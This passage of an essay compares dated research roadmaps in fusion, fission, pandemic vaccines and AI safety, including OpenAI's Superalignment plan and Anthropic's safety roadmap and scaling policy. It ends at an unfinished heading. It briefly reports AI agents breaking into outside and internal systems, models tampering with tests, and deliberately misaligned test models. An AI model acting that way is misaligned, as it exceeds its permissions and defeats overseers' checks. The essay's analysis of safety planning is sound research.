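It is also unclear what would count as meeting the 2015 target. If running a sodium-cooled fast reactor was enough, the target was met 35 years early, because Russia's BN-600 has run since 1980 (World Nuclear News, *BN-1200 targeted for construction start in 2027*, 2026). But the planners wanted a whole system that also recycled its fuel and could compete on cost, and they missed that goal.

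Dates were more reliable for reactors that already had funding. The Generation IV International Forum's *GIF 2010 Annual Report* forecast that Russia's next sodium reactor, the BN-800, would start its chain reaction in 2014, and it did. The report also forecast that France and Japan would build demonstration reactors in the 2020s, but France cancelled its project in 2019 and Japan has not built one. Russia was already building the BN-800 when the forum made its forecast, while the other two projects still needed approval.

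### Fusion dates in 2026

American fusion planners tried again in 1990. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee (1990) proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040, provided that funding rose immediately. Dean reports that the committee wanted the annual budget to reach $620 million by 1996. In 1995, according to AIP, a presidential panel called both dates reasonable if the money was available. The following year Congress cut the budget to $244 million and told the Energy Department to stop working to a schedule. Funding had again fallen short of the plan, and 2025 passed without a demonstration plant.

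The latest official plan dates from June 2026. More than 800 scientists and engineers contributed to it, and it describes what the country must build to commercialise fusion within a decade (Marshall, *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, 2026). The administration's budget proposal for the next year would cut fusion funding by about $40 million. In April, an Energy Department agency had promised a record $135 million for fusion technology (Axios, *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts*, 2026).

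The European roadmap of 2012 aimed for electricity from fusion by 2050, using a demonstration plant whose design depends on results from ITER. If ITER first burns deuterium and tritium in 2039, European engineers would have eleven years to learn from the results and build the plant by 2050. China is building a smaller tokamak, BEST, which its builders said in 2025 they would finish by the end of 2027.

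Private money has made the old defence easier to test. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* cites a survey in which fusion companies reported raising nearly $9 billion between 2021 and 2025. The American government spent about the same on magnetic fusion between 1953 and 2000, although those dollars were worth much more.

The companies' dates have slipped too, but so far by less than ITER's. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the best-funded of them, planned to switch on its test tokamak in 2025 and now expects to do so in 2027. It wants to open a power plant in the early 2030s. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028, so it is too early to tell whether it will meet that date. Lockheed Martin said in 2014 that it could have a prototype of a reactor small enough to fit on a truck within five years, but it never produced one.

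### Steps that money did not shorten

Money can pay for more researchers and several designs at once, but some parts of reactor development, such as testing materials, still take years. Neutrons from the fuel gradually weaken the reactor's walls by knocking atoms out of place. Engineers who want a part to last five years must show that it can survive as many neutrons as would hit it in that time. A stronger neutron source shortens the test, but somebody has to build the source first.

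The 1976 planners wanted a $500 million reactor for testing materials and engineering to start in 1988, ten years before the demonstration plant. The United States never built the test reactor. In 2002, the fission planners warned that the world might not have enough facilities for exposing fuels and materials to neutrons. Russia is building a fast research reactor, MBIR, for such tests. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, announced only in November 2026 that two of the reactor's steam generators were complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Steam generators progress for Leningrad II and MBIR* (2026).

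Construction also takes years even when a government is committed to it. Russia began building its lead-cooled reactor, BREST-OD-300, in 2021 and hoped to start operating it in 2026. World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026) reports that builders were still working on the turbine's foundation in October 2026.

Licensing depends more on the law than on money. ITER's managers had to agree on a new step-by-step approach with the French regulator. In the United States, a recent law has made the rules for fusion much clearer. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Bringing Fusion Energy to the Grid* argues that companies now need more academic research and better supply chains.

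The 1976 planners recognised that money could shorten the work only so far. Even under Logic V, in which the government would have granted every reasonable request immediately, they expected the plant to take about fourteen years.

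## Vaccines: preparing for a disease that has not yet appeared

Unlike the fusion planners of 1976, who knew what they wanted to build, vaccine researchers preparing for the next pandemic don't know when it will start or which virus will cause it. A vaccine trains the immune system to recognise part of a particular virus, so researchers can't finish one until they have found the virus.

Researchers can do much of the work on a vaccine before the disease appears. Suppose a vaccine takes twelve years from first research to use, and eleven of those years go to questions whose answers are the same for a whole group of viruses. If researchers settle those questions beforehand, they will need only one more year once an outbreak starts. They can do this without knowing when the vaccine will be needed, but they have to guess which group the virus will come from.

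### One virus from each family

Biologists group viruses that share a structure and a way of working into families, such as the coronaviruses and the filoviruses, which include Ebola. In April 2020 Graham and Corbett, in *Prototype pathogen approach for pandemic preparedness*, proposed studying at least one member of each family that threatens people, on the theory that a vaccine design for one virus will probably suit its relatives. Both worked at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), an American government institute, and had just helped design a Covid-19 vaccine this way.

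Graham and Corbett counted 25 virus families known to infect humans, with about 120 viruses that could pose a risk. Thirteen of the families included a virus with a licensed vaccine. For each virus chosen to represent a family, called a prototype, researchers would work out the shape of its surface proteins, find animals to test vaccines on, and take a candidate vaccine through Phase 1, a small trial that mainly checks safety. For the other known threats in the family, they would stop at animal tests. Graham and Corbett thought all this would take ten to twenty years.

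NIAID adopted a version that covers fewer virus families but goes further with each. *Prototype Pathogen Approach for Vaccine and Monoclonal Antibody Development* (Cassetti, Pierson and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIAID chose ten families that seemed likely to cause a pandemic and had received too little research. It planned to take their prototypes through the larger Phase 2 trials. It left out coronaviruses and influenza because they already had their own programmes.

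People disagree about how many viral families to cover. In *Viral Families With Pandemic Potential*, Adalja and Inglesby (2025) argue that only some of the 25 lack good drugs or vaccines and can spread widely through the air. According to *Public health round-up*, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, want research on every family that infects humans, whatever its apparent risk. Covering fewer families would cost less, but it would probably leave out Ebola and its relatives, which spread mainly through body fluids and can kill thousands of people without causing a pandemic.

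### What was ready before Covid-19

Two lines of earlier research made the first Covid-19 vaccines possible. One concerned messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for a viral protein in tiny droplets of fat, and the body's cells make the protein. Researchers first got this to work in mice in 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of mRNA's building blocks stopped immune cells from reacting to it as an invader. To target another virus, a manufacturer mainly has to change the mRNA sequence. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, write that a protein vaccine typically takes more than a year to produce for trials, while one made of genetic material takes a few weeks.

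The other line of research concerned the spike, the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. Researchers had learned to hold a similar protein on RSV, a common respiratory virus, in its earlier shape. After the coronavirus MERS appeared in 2012, they found that they could do the same with its spike by replacing two of the protein's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one. The change also worked on the original SARS virus and on a coronavirus that causes colds.

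Corbett and colleagues then combined the two and protected mice from a lethal dose of MERS. They also gave some mice too little vaccine to protect them fully, to check whether it would make the disease worse, as early vaccines against RSV and measles had done in some children. These mice lost some weight and recovered.

### From genome to authorisation

Chinese scientists released the genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. The table traces the development of the vaccine by NIAID and the American company Moderna.

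| Date in 2020 | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | 1 | researchers finish the spike design |
| January 15 | 5 | production for human trials starts |
| March 16 | 66 | Phase 1 starts |
| May 29 | 140 | Phase 2 starts |
| July 27 | 199 | Phase 3 starts, with about 30,000 people |
| November 16 | 311 | Moderna announces the first efficacy results |
| December 18 | 343 | the United States authorises emergency use |

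The design took a day because researchers only had to make the two proline changes at the matching places in the new spike, which they did on a computer without further experiments. Four-fifths of the 343 days came after the first volunteer was injected.

It is harder to say which part of the earlier research mattered most. The vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca used a spike without the proline changes, and Britain authorised it on December 30, so a usable vaccine didn't require those changes. But Oxford had also prepared, by testing a MERS vaccine of the same type in people. The German company CureVac used the stabilised spike but not the altered mRNA, and its vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases. The comparison is rough, because CureVac also gave a lower dose and tested its vaccine against newer variants, but it suggests that altering the mRNA mattered at least as much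 as stabilising the spike.

### What money could shorten, and what it could not

Companies normally wait for the results of one stage of vaccine development before they pay for the next, but in 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna started making doses for the first trial while researchers were still testing the vaccine in mice, and built up production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. In August the American government agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, four months before regulators authorised the vaccine.

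Buying at risk this way saves time without skipping tests, but some of the money goes to vaccines that fail or come late. The American government had also promised up to $2.1 billion to Sanofi and GSK, which announced in December 2020 that their vaccine would be delayed because it worked poorly in older people.

The last trial was harder to shorten. Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted companies to follow at least half of them for two months after the second dose. Even if all 30,000 had received their first dose on the same day, the trial would have lasted about three months.

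A trial also can't finish until enough people fall ill, so the trials went quickly partly because the epidemic was so bad. In Moderna's final analysis, there were 185 cases among people who had received a placebo and 11 among a similar number who had received the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. The 185 cases were only about 1.2% of the placebo group. If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the same trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect them.

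Manufacturing also took time. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, NIAID's former director recalled that producing enough vaccine took 300 days, even with the government's emergency programme.

### Was it luck?

Sceptics can point out that the pandemic happened to come from one of the few virus families researchers had prepared for. *Viral Prototypes for Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) describes Covid-19 as proof that the approach is feasible, but says the field is less prepared for other families of concern. The virus was also a fairly easy target for a vaccine. HIV enters cells with a protein of the same general class as the spike, yet forty years of research have not produced an HIV vaccine.

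One reply is that researchers studied coronaviruses because they expected trouble from them. *Protein nanoparticle vaccines induce potent neutralizing antibody responses against MERS-CoV* counts three coronaviruses that caused epidemics or pandemics within twenty years, so it was reasonable to expect another. But many planners had worried more about influenza, so the success could still have been partly luck. A better reply is that the objection supports preparing for more virus families, because studying ten would make success depend less on having picked the right one.

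The MERS research also helped against a different disease from the one it studied. *MERS-CoV RBD-mRNA Presents Better Immunogenicity and Protection than the Spike-mRNA* reports roughly 2,640 MERS cases and 958 deaths by October 2025, and still no approved vaccine. In 2019, anyone judging the research by whether it had produced a MERS vaccine would have called it a failure.

Alignment researchers could prepare in a similar way, by studying how today's models tamper with tests and hoping that the remedies transfer to more capable ones. Virologists have more reason for that hope, because related viruses share a structure that researchers can examine. They also have a list of the virus families they need to cover, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways AI systems might fail.

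### The 100 Days Mission and an Ebola outbreak

In 2021 CEPI and the G7 governments adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The target is counted from identification because nobody knows in advance when a vaccine will be needed. On Moderna's COVID-19 timetable, day 100 came after the first trial had started but before the second.

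Fauci called the goal "wishful thinking in some respects". He thought that if a vaccine for a related virus had already been through Phase 1, researchers could go straight to an efficacy trial and might have good evidence within 100 days. He doubted that they could run a 30,000-person trial or make enough doses for everyone in that time.

In 2026, a large outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested vaccine preparedness. It was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola. Lurie and Kelland (2026) describe the response from inside CEPI in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*. Within two weeks of the emergency declaration, CEPI was funding three vaccines based on different technologies, much as NIST kept several families of codes. One manufacturer made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in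 14 days. Volunteers received the first doses 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

One hundred days after the declaration, there was still no approved Bundibugyo vaccine. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) dates the start of the efficacy trial to October 26. The trial began with Ervebo, a vaccine licensed for the Zaire type. The first vaccine designed for Bundibugyo was added on November 30, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was nearly 200 days after the declaration, similar to Moderna's large Covid-19 trial, which started on day 199. By November 30, the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

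Lurie and Kelland still think the 100-day goal is achievable if governments pay for more preparation. So far, preparation has shortened the time to the first injection much more than the time from that injection to a proven vaccine.

Researchers could have done more of this work in advance. Scientists identified Bundibugyo in 2007, and it caused another outbreak in 2012 (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). A close relative of the virus already had a licensed vaccine, which made this a very easy case for the prototype approach. But somebody still had to pay to adapt the design and take it through Phase 1, and nobody did before the outbreak.

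### Research roadmaps and their grades

The Center for Infectious Disease Research and Policy (CIDRAP) at the University of Minnesota writes many of the field's roadmaps. It worked on WHO's roadmaps for Ebola and Marburg, Lassa, Nipah and Zika, then wrote its own for influenza and coronavirus vaccines. The Ebola roadmap did not lead to a Bundibugyo vaccine in time for 2026.

The 2021 influenza roadmap has been graded in the most detail. It aims for better seasonal vaccines and for vaccines that would protect against many strains, including ones that have not yet infected people. *Accomplishments and challenges in developing improved influenza vaccines* (Ostrowsky, Vestin and colleagues, 2025) grades the roadmap's 93 milestones as of May 2025.

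| Grade | All milestones | High-priority milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or partly accomplished | 16 | 5 |
| In progress | 67 | 29 |
| No progress found | 10 | 1 |

These grades are generous. A milestone counted as partly accomplished if one aspect of it was complete, and as in progress if the team found any research that moved it towards completion. CIDRAP was also grading its own roadmap, and had revised, merged or dropped some milestones. The published list of high-priority milestones gives no dates, so readers can't use it to calculate how late any milestone was.

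A committee or an institute could arrange many of the completed milestones, such as workshops, a database of vaccine candidates and a tracker of research funding. The hardest scientific questions remain open. All seven high-priority milestones in immunology are still in progress, including one on how a person's first encounter with influenza shapes later immunity. Still, 13 broadly protective vaccine candidates were in clinical trials.

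*A research and development (R&D) roadmap for broadly protective coronavirus vaccines* describes how a team began in 2022 by listing the obstacles, then worked with 39 outside experts to draft milestones for addressing them. The University of Minnesota launched the roadmap in 2023 and, with money from CEPI, has since turned it into a website that tracks progress continuously.

The 100 Days Mission has a scorecard too, which tracks research funding, products in development and other conditions for responding quickly to WHO's priority diseases. The mission's secretariat, IPPS, covers 2025 in its *Fifth Implementation Report*, which accompanies the latest scorecard. According to the report, cuts to health and research budgets and the closure of large American programmes disrupted work on vaccines, drugs and tests, and the mission depends on very few funders.

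### Money between outbreaks

Interest in a disease tends to fade with the outbreak. Peter Hotez, a vaccine researcher in Texas, told Congress in March 2020 that his team had made a SARS vaccine by 2016 but could not find the money to test it in people. Companies have little reason to pay for a vaccine against a rare disease, since it may never have many buyers. Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* gives this as the reason there is no Bundibugyo vaccine, and Jimenez and Nsofor (2026), in *Congo-Kinshasa*, also blame a lack of investment rather than a lack of science. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* argues that research on a prototype virus such as Nipah should not depend on the sales of a single vaccine, because much of its value is in what it teaches about related viruses.

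This pattern continued after Covid-19. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A year later, with the Bundibugyo outbreak still spreading, CEPI still needed another $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

NIAID has changed course as well. CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reports that experts expect the order to weaken the country's response to future diseases. In September, Hull (2026) reported in *Global Health Watch* that a ten-year agreement could move much of the institute's research money to the Department of Defense. The following month NIH, its parent agency, revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But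 With New Restrictions* (2026). Graham and Corbett had proposed searching bats, rodents and other animals for new viruses as the first step in preparing for a pandemic.

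## AI companies' and researchers' own safety plans, and how they have fared

AI companies have tied some of their safety plans to dates and others to *capability thresholds*, which are stated levels of AI ability at which a company must have stronger safeguards. The oldest plan dates only from 2023, but several deadlines have passed, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had reached one of its most important thresholds.

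### OpenAI's four-year plan

In July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that existing training methods rely on people to judge what a model does, which they won't be able to do for systems far more capable than they are. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive before 2030, which is two and a half years after its July 2027 deadline.

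Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's new team. They wanted to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to do the rest of the work. To find out whether they could trust it, they planned to have other AI systems help people evaluate difficult work and search for bad behaviour. They would also deliberately train some models to misbehave and check whether their tests caught them. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

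The announcement defined success as evidence that would convince other researchers the problem was solved. It set no earlier milestones, so an outsider could not have checked after two years whether the work was on schedule.

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never got anything close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for extra computing power. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

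Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and nearly all the rest in the fourth year. The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year after that, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

Like the fusion schedules of 1976, the four-year target was conditional on resources, and the team never got them. The team's end is therefore little evidence about whether four years would have been enough. But unlike the fusion planners, who were waiting for money from Congress, OpenAI controlled its own computing power. If the company had published how much the team would get each year, outsiders could have seen within months that the plan was failing.

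### OpenAI's later dates

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two more dates, September 2026 for an intern-level AI research assistant and 2028 for a full AI researcher. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) describes them as goals. The Information calls them a prediction by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and gives the second date as March 2028.

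OpenAI reached the first goal on time. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every day of human work. The AI systems still needed a lot of guidance. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

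OpenAI gave no date for solving alignment this time. It wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement, and could not assume that safety research would keep pace. It hopes that the automated researcher will also work on alignment, much as the Superalignment team had hoped. But people need to be able to trust that researcher first, so at least some alignment methods are needed by March 2028, which is 15 months away as of December 2026.

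### Grading Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Frontier Safety Roadmap in February 2026. The roadmap sets goals with target dates for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) and preserves the original wording of goals it has finished, changed or dropped in *Previous goals* (2026). The table shows the status of the goals after the log entries of October 19, 2026.

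| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | finished March 29, no new goal followed |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | done by April 2 |
| First phase of a mock high-security research environment | May 15, 2026 | moved to September 30, then broadly met |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | met |
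| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | declared met on July 8 |
| Keep Claude in line with its constitution | October 1, 2026 | partly met, retired October 19 |
| Outperform outsiders at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | met October 6, 2026 |
| Automated investigations of attacks | January 1, 2027 | open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | January 1, 2027 | open |
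| Broad security improvements | July 1, 2027 | open |

The clearest success was in finding jailbreaks, ways to get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for them and wanted an internal method that did at least as well as all of them together. It built an automated system and tested it on eight questions about biological weapons, against three generations of filters that block answers to such questions. The system matched the best human attempt in one of the 24 combinations and beat it in the other 23. It took one or two days, while the outsiders took weeks or months. Anthropic met its goal almost three months early.

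The mock research environment is harder to grade. Anthropic wanted to find out how its researchers would work under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. In May it postponed the first phase so staff could work on the broad security improvements. By the new date it had a prototype and an inventory of the controls it would need, but it had done little on physical security, which was part of the plan. The work was on time by the revised date but 138 days late by the original one. Anthropic's archive is useful because the latest version of a roadmap doesn't show delays like this.

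After the report on customer data, Anthropic was due either to set a new goal or to announce that it wouldn't. It announced that it wouldn't set one, saying it had started a major project on data retention and didn't think another public deadline would help.

The alignment goal concerned Claude's constitution, a public document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic kept the document up to date and tested its models against it. It also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to assess recent models. It tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had planned. A new review of the training data found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely.

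In October, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals work best for alignment. It still plans to publish each new version of the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas without a dated goal of its own.

### Why the measurable goals did better

The goals that Anthropic finished had clear end points, such as a comparison of two lists of jailbreaks, a report or a working prototype. The alignment goal required "systematic" assessments and "thorough" testing, and no single result would have shown that Anthropic had done enough. The 2021 influenza roadmap had a similar problem, since its completed milestones were often workshops and databases, while its hardest scientific questions remained unanswered.

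A more favourable explanation is that the alignment goal mostly described things Anthropic already did, as the goal's original text stated. A deadline adds little once a practice is routine, so retiring the goal may have done no harm. But if this explanation is right, the roadmap never had a dated alignment goal that required a new scientific result. Anthropic could have set one, such as identifying nine out of ten models that another team had secretly trained to tamper with tests. Even that goal would be imperfect, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that arises unintentionally.

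The sample is also small. Anthropic has kept the goal of monitoring all critical AI development, which is nearly as vague as the alignment goal, though the target date hasn't arrived.

Anthropic stated how confident it was in most of its goals. It was highly confident that it would finish the data report and start the security projects. It finished the report three days early and had started the projects by the day after the target. It was only moderately confident about finding jailbreaks, but finished that work early. For the alignment assessments, it was more confident about the parts that did not need interpretability. But interpretability became a regular part of its assessments, while the testing of its safety arguments fell short. A few more years of such statements would show how well the company can forecast its own research.

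Anthropic says it publishes the goals mainly to make its departments work together on safety, and hopes other developers will copy the idea. It calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to keep secret. They would have liked it to promise a minimum level of staff or spending for each goal, which the Superalignment plan also lacked. They still think the roadmap makes it easier to judge how realistic the company's plans are. Another review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found the roadmap "mostly very high level" but with some good details.

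### Plans without dates

Anthropic's older plan, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, set no dates for its safeguards. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need better filters and better protection against theft. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. The May 2025 version let the company deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

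With this design, the company doesn't have to guess when a capability will arrive. It doesn't pay for safeguards years before it needs them if progress is slow, and the deadline for having them automatically becomes earlier if progress is fast. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

The policy worked fairly well at first. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025 along with tighter security. The later levels caused more trouble. Anthropic had left them mostly undefined, expecting to know more about the necessary safeguards by the time it needed them.

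Other plans also relied on such policies. Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist in 2024 that divided the work into three stages. Developers would first prepare, then use AI systems about as capable as human experts to do much of the remaining safety research, and finally deal with systems far beyond human ability. He marked the stages partly by the safety levels in Anthropic's policy.

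*Have we already lost* (2026), a review of the field's strategy, describes a similar plan as the leading one in 2024. Safety policies would buy time by pausing development when models became dangerous. Researchers would then use AI systems that were capable but not too capable to do useful work, and turn that work into technical and political solutions. According to the review, people put the least effort into planning that last step, and many hoped to improvise.

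### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. It gave three main reasons.

- It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.
- The safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide, especially protection of its models from the most capable foreign intelligence services.

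The most important reason to plan research is that thresholds are hard to measure. By 2026 Anthropic's models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the models would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials are also calendar-bound, and more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

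In a 2025 paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind described a closely related problem, which it called the "evidence dilemma". Developers have to prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary. If they wait for the evidence, they may run out of time to do the research, but if they start early, they may prepare for the wrong danger. Google DeepMind proposes to prepare now for capabilities it can foresee and leave others until later. This depends on AI improving smoothly enough that each new danger can be foreseen before it arrives.

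Anthropic had a similar difficulty with AI that does AI research. Its old policy required a detailed safety case once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model had not reached that level, but said the judgement was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold. The only remaining threshold for AI research corresponds to the next level up in the old policy.

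The evaluation group METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. It no longer implies that the company will pause whenever it can't keep risks acceptably low, although Anthropic says it still may. The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace.

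Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model that is too dangerous. But they doubt the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. The old policy also had an escape clause for cases where competitors had weaker safeguards. And because crossing a threshold could be very expensive, the policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed one.

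The second part of *Have we already lost* is gloomier. Its writer, who had helped propose such policies, now thinks voluntary commitments by individual companies are unlikely to hold. The writer adds that AI has advanced quickly and that the more ambitious alignment research has largely not paid off, but still concludes that the field has not lost, partly because everyday work on aligning current models has gone better than expected.

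### A threshold that arrived before the dates

The threshold for AI research in Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) can be met in two ways. The first, as set in July 2026, is models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve by a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of such progress in one year would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

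On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors with the company's other statements.

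Counting expected progress is sensible because tests of finished models measure how fast research was going months ago, so a company that waits for them will react late. Anthropic admitted in another filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report that progress was already 1.97 times the normal rate, just below the threshold of 2. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

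The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to have in place at this threshold. By November 10, Anthropic had met its jailbreak goal and finished the first security prototypes. It was regularly assessing the alignment of its models, although it had retired the goal that set a deadline for this. But its target date for recording and monitoring all critical AI development was January 1, 2027, more than seven weeks away. In its roadmap, Anthropic had called it plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and it expected to have met most of its goals by then.

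Anthropic may have declared the threshold before the acceleration fully arrived, so this doesn't prove that it was late. The company didn't say in the filing when it expects the full acceleration, so outsiders can't work out how much time is left. In October Anthropic also promised to publish, by January 15, 2027, either a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one.

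### What happens when a threshold holds up one model

A company can respond quickly to a safety threshold and may still be slowed down little, as OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows. In July, after its AI agents broke into outside and internal systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security. On August 7, early evidence suggested that its new model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI then allowed researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments.

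In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI's researchers made up for about 85% of the decline by using more on other models. A threshold that applies to one model can therefore protect people from that model while research on its successors continues. Such a pause may give alignment researchers very little extra time before the next generation.

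### Planning for different amounts of time

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, sorted plans by how much time developers would have to reduce the risk of misaligned AI. In Plan A, governments reach a strong international agreement and slow development for perhaps ten years. In Plan B, the American government helps its companies keep their lead, which gives them one to three years to work on the problem. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of a few months to work on it. In Plan D, the company doesn't take the risk very seriously, and at most a few dozen people inside it do what they can to reduce it.

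This resembles the fusion planners' five schedules for five levels of funding. It lets researchers decide what they would do in each case, and which work would be useful in all of them, without agreeing on which case is most likely. Political support affects the two fields differently, because more money would have brought fusion power sooner, while a stronger agreement on AI would give researchers longer to finish.

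AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a version of Plan A in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a "wish list" and a road map.

*AI 2040* therefore treats the need date as something governments can change, and its dates depend on their doing so. If they don't act and superintelligence arrives in 2030, a research programme that relied on the extra ten years would be far too late.

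### Dates and thresholds compared

A date tells people when to start and lets outsiders see when the work is late. But it doesn't change when AI advances faster than expected, so a team could meet every deadline and still finish after the capability arrives. A capability threshold takes effect sooner if AI advances faster, but companies may not recognise it until they have crossed it, and the research will still take just as long.

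A threshold therefore has to come early enough to leave time for the work. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to develop, and AI normally takes 24 months to go from the threshold to the dangerous capability. Researchers who start at the threshold will finish with six months to spare. If AI progress doubles in speed, the dangerous capability will arrive after 12 months, and the safeguard will be six months late unless the research speeds up too. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is such a doubling, so crossing it is a reason to check whether the other thresholds still leave enough time.

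## What the cases share, and how accurate dated forecasts have been

A plan that relies on dates depends on the accuracy of the forecasts behind them. The six cases contain dozens of dated forecasts, but these forecasts are a poor sample because people mostly write about famous successes and expensive failures. Several researchers have collected large numbers of old technology forecasts and checked how many came true. The share that came true ranges from 14% to 89%, largely because the researchers counted different things as a success.

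### From 14% to 89%

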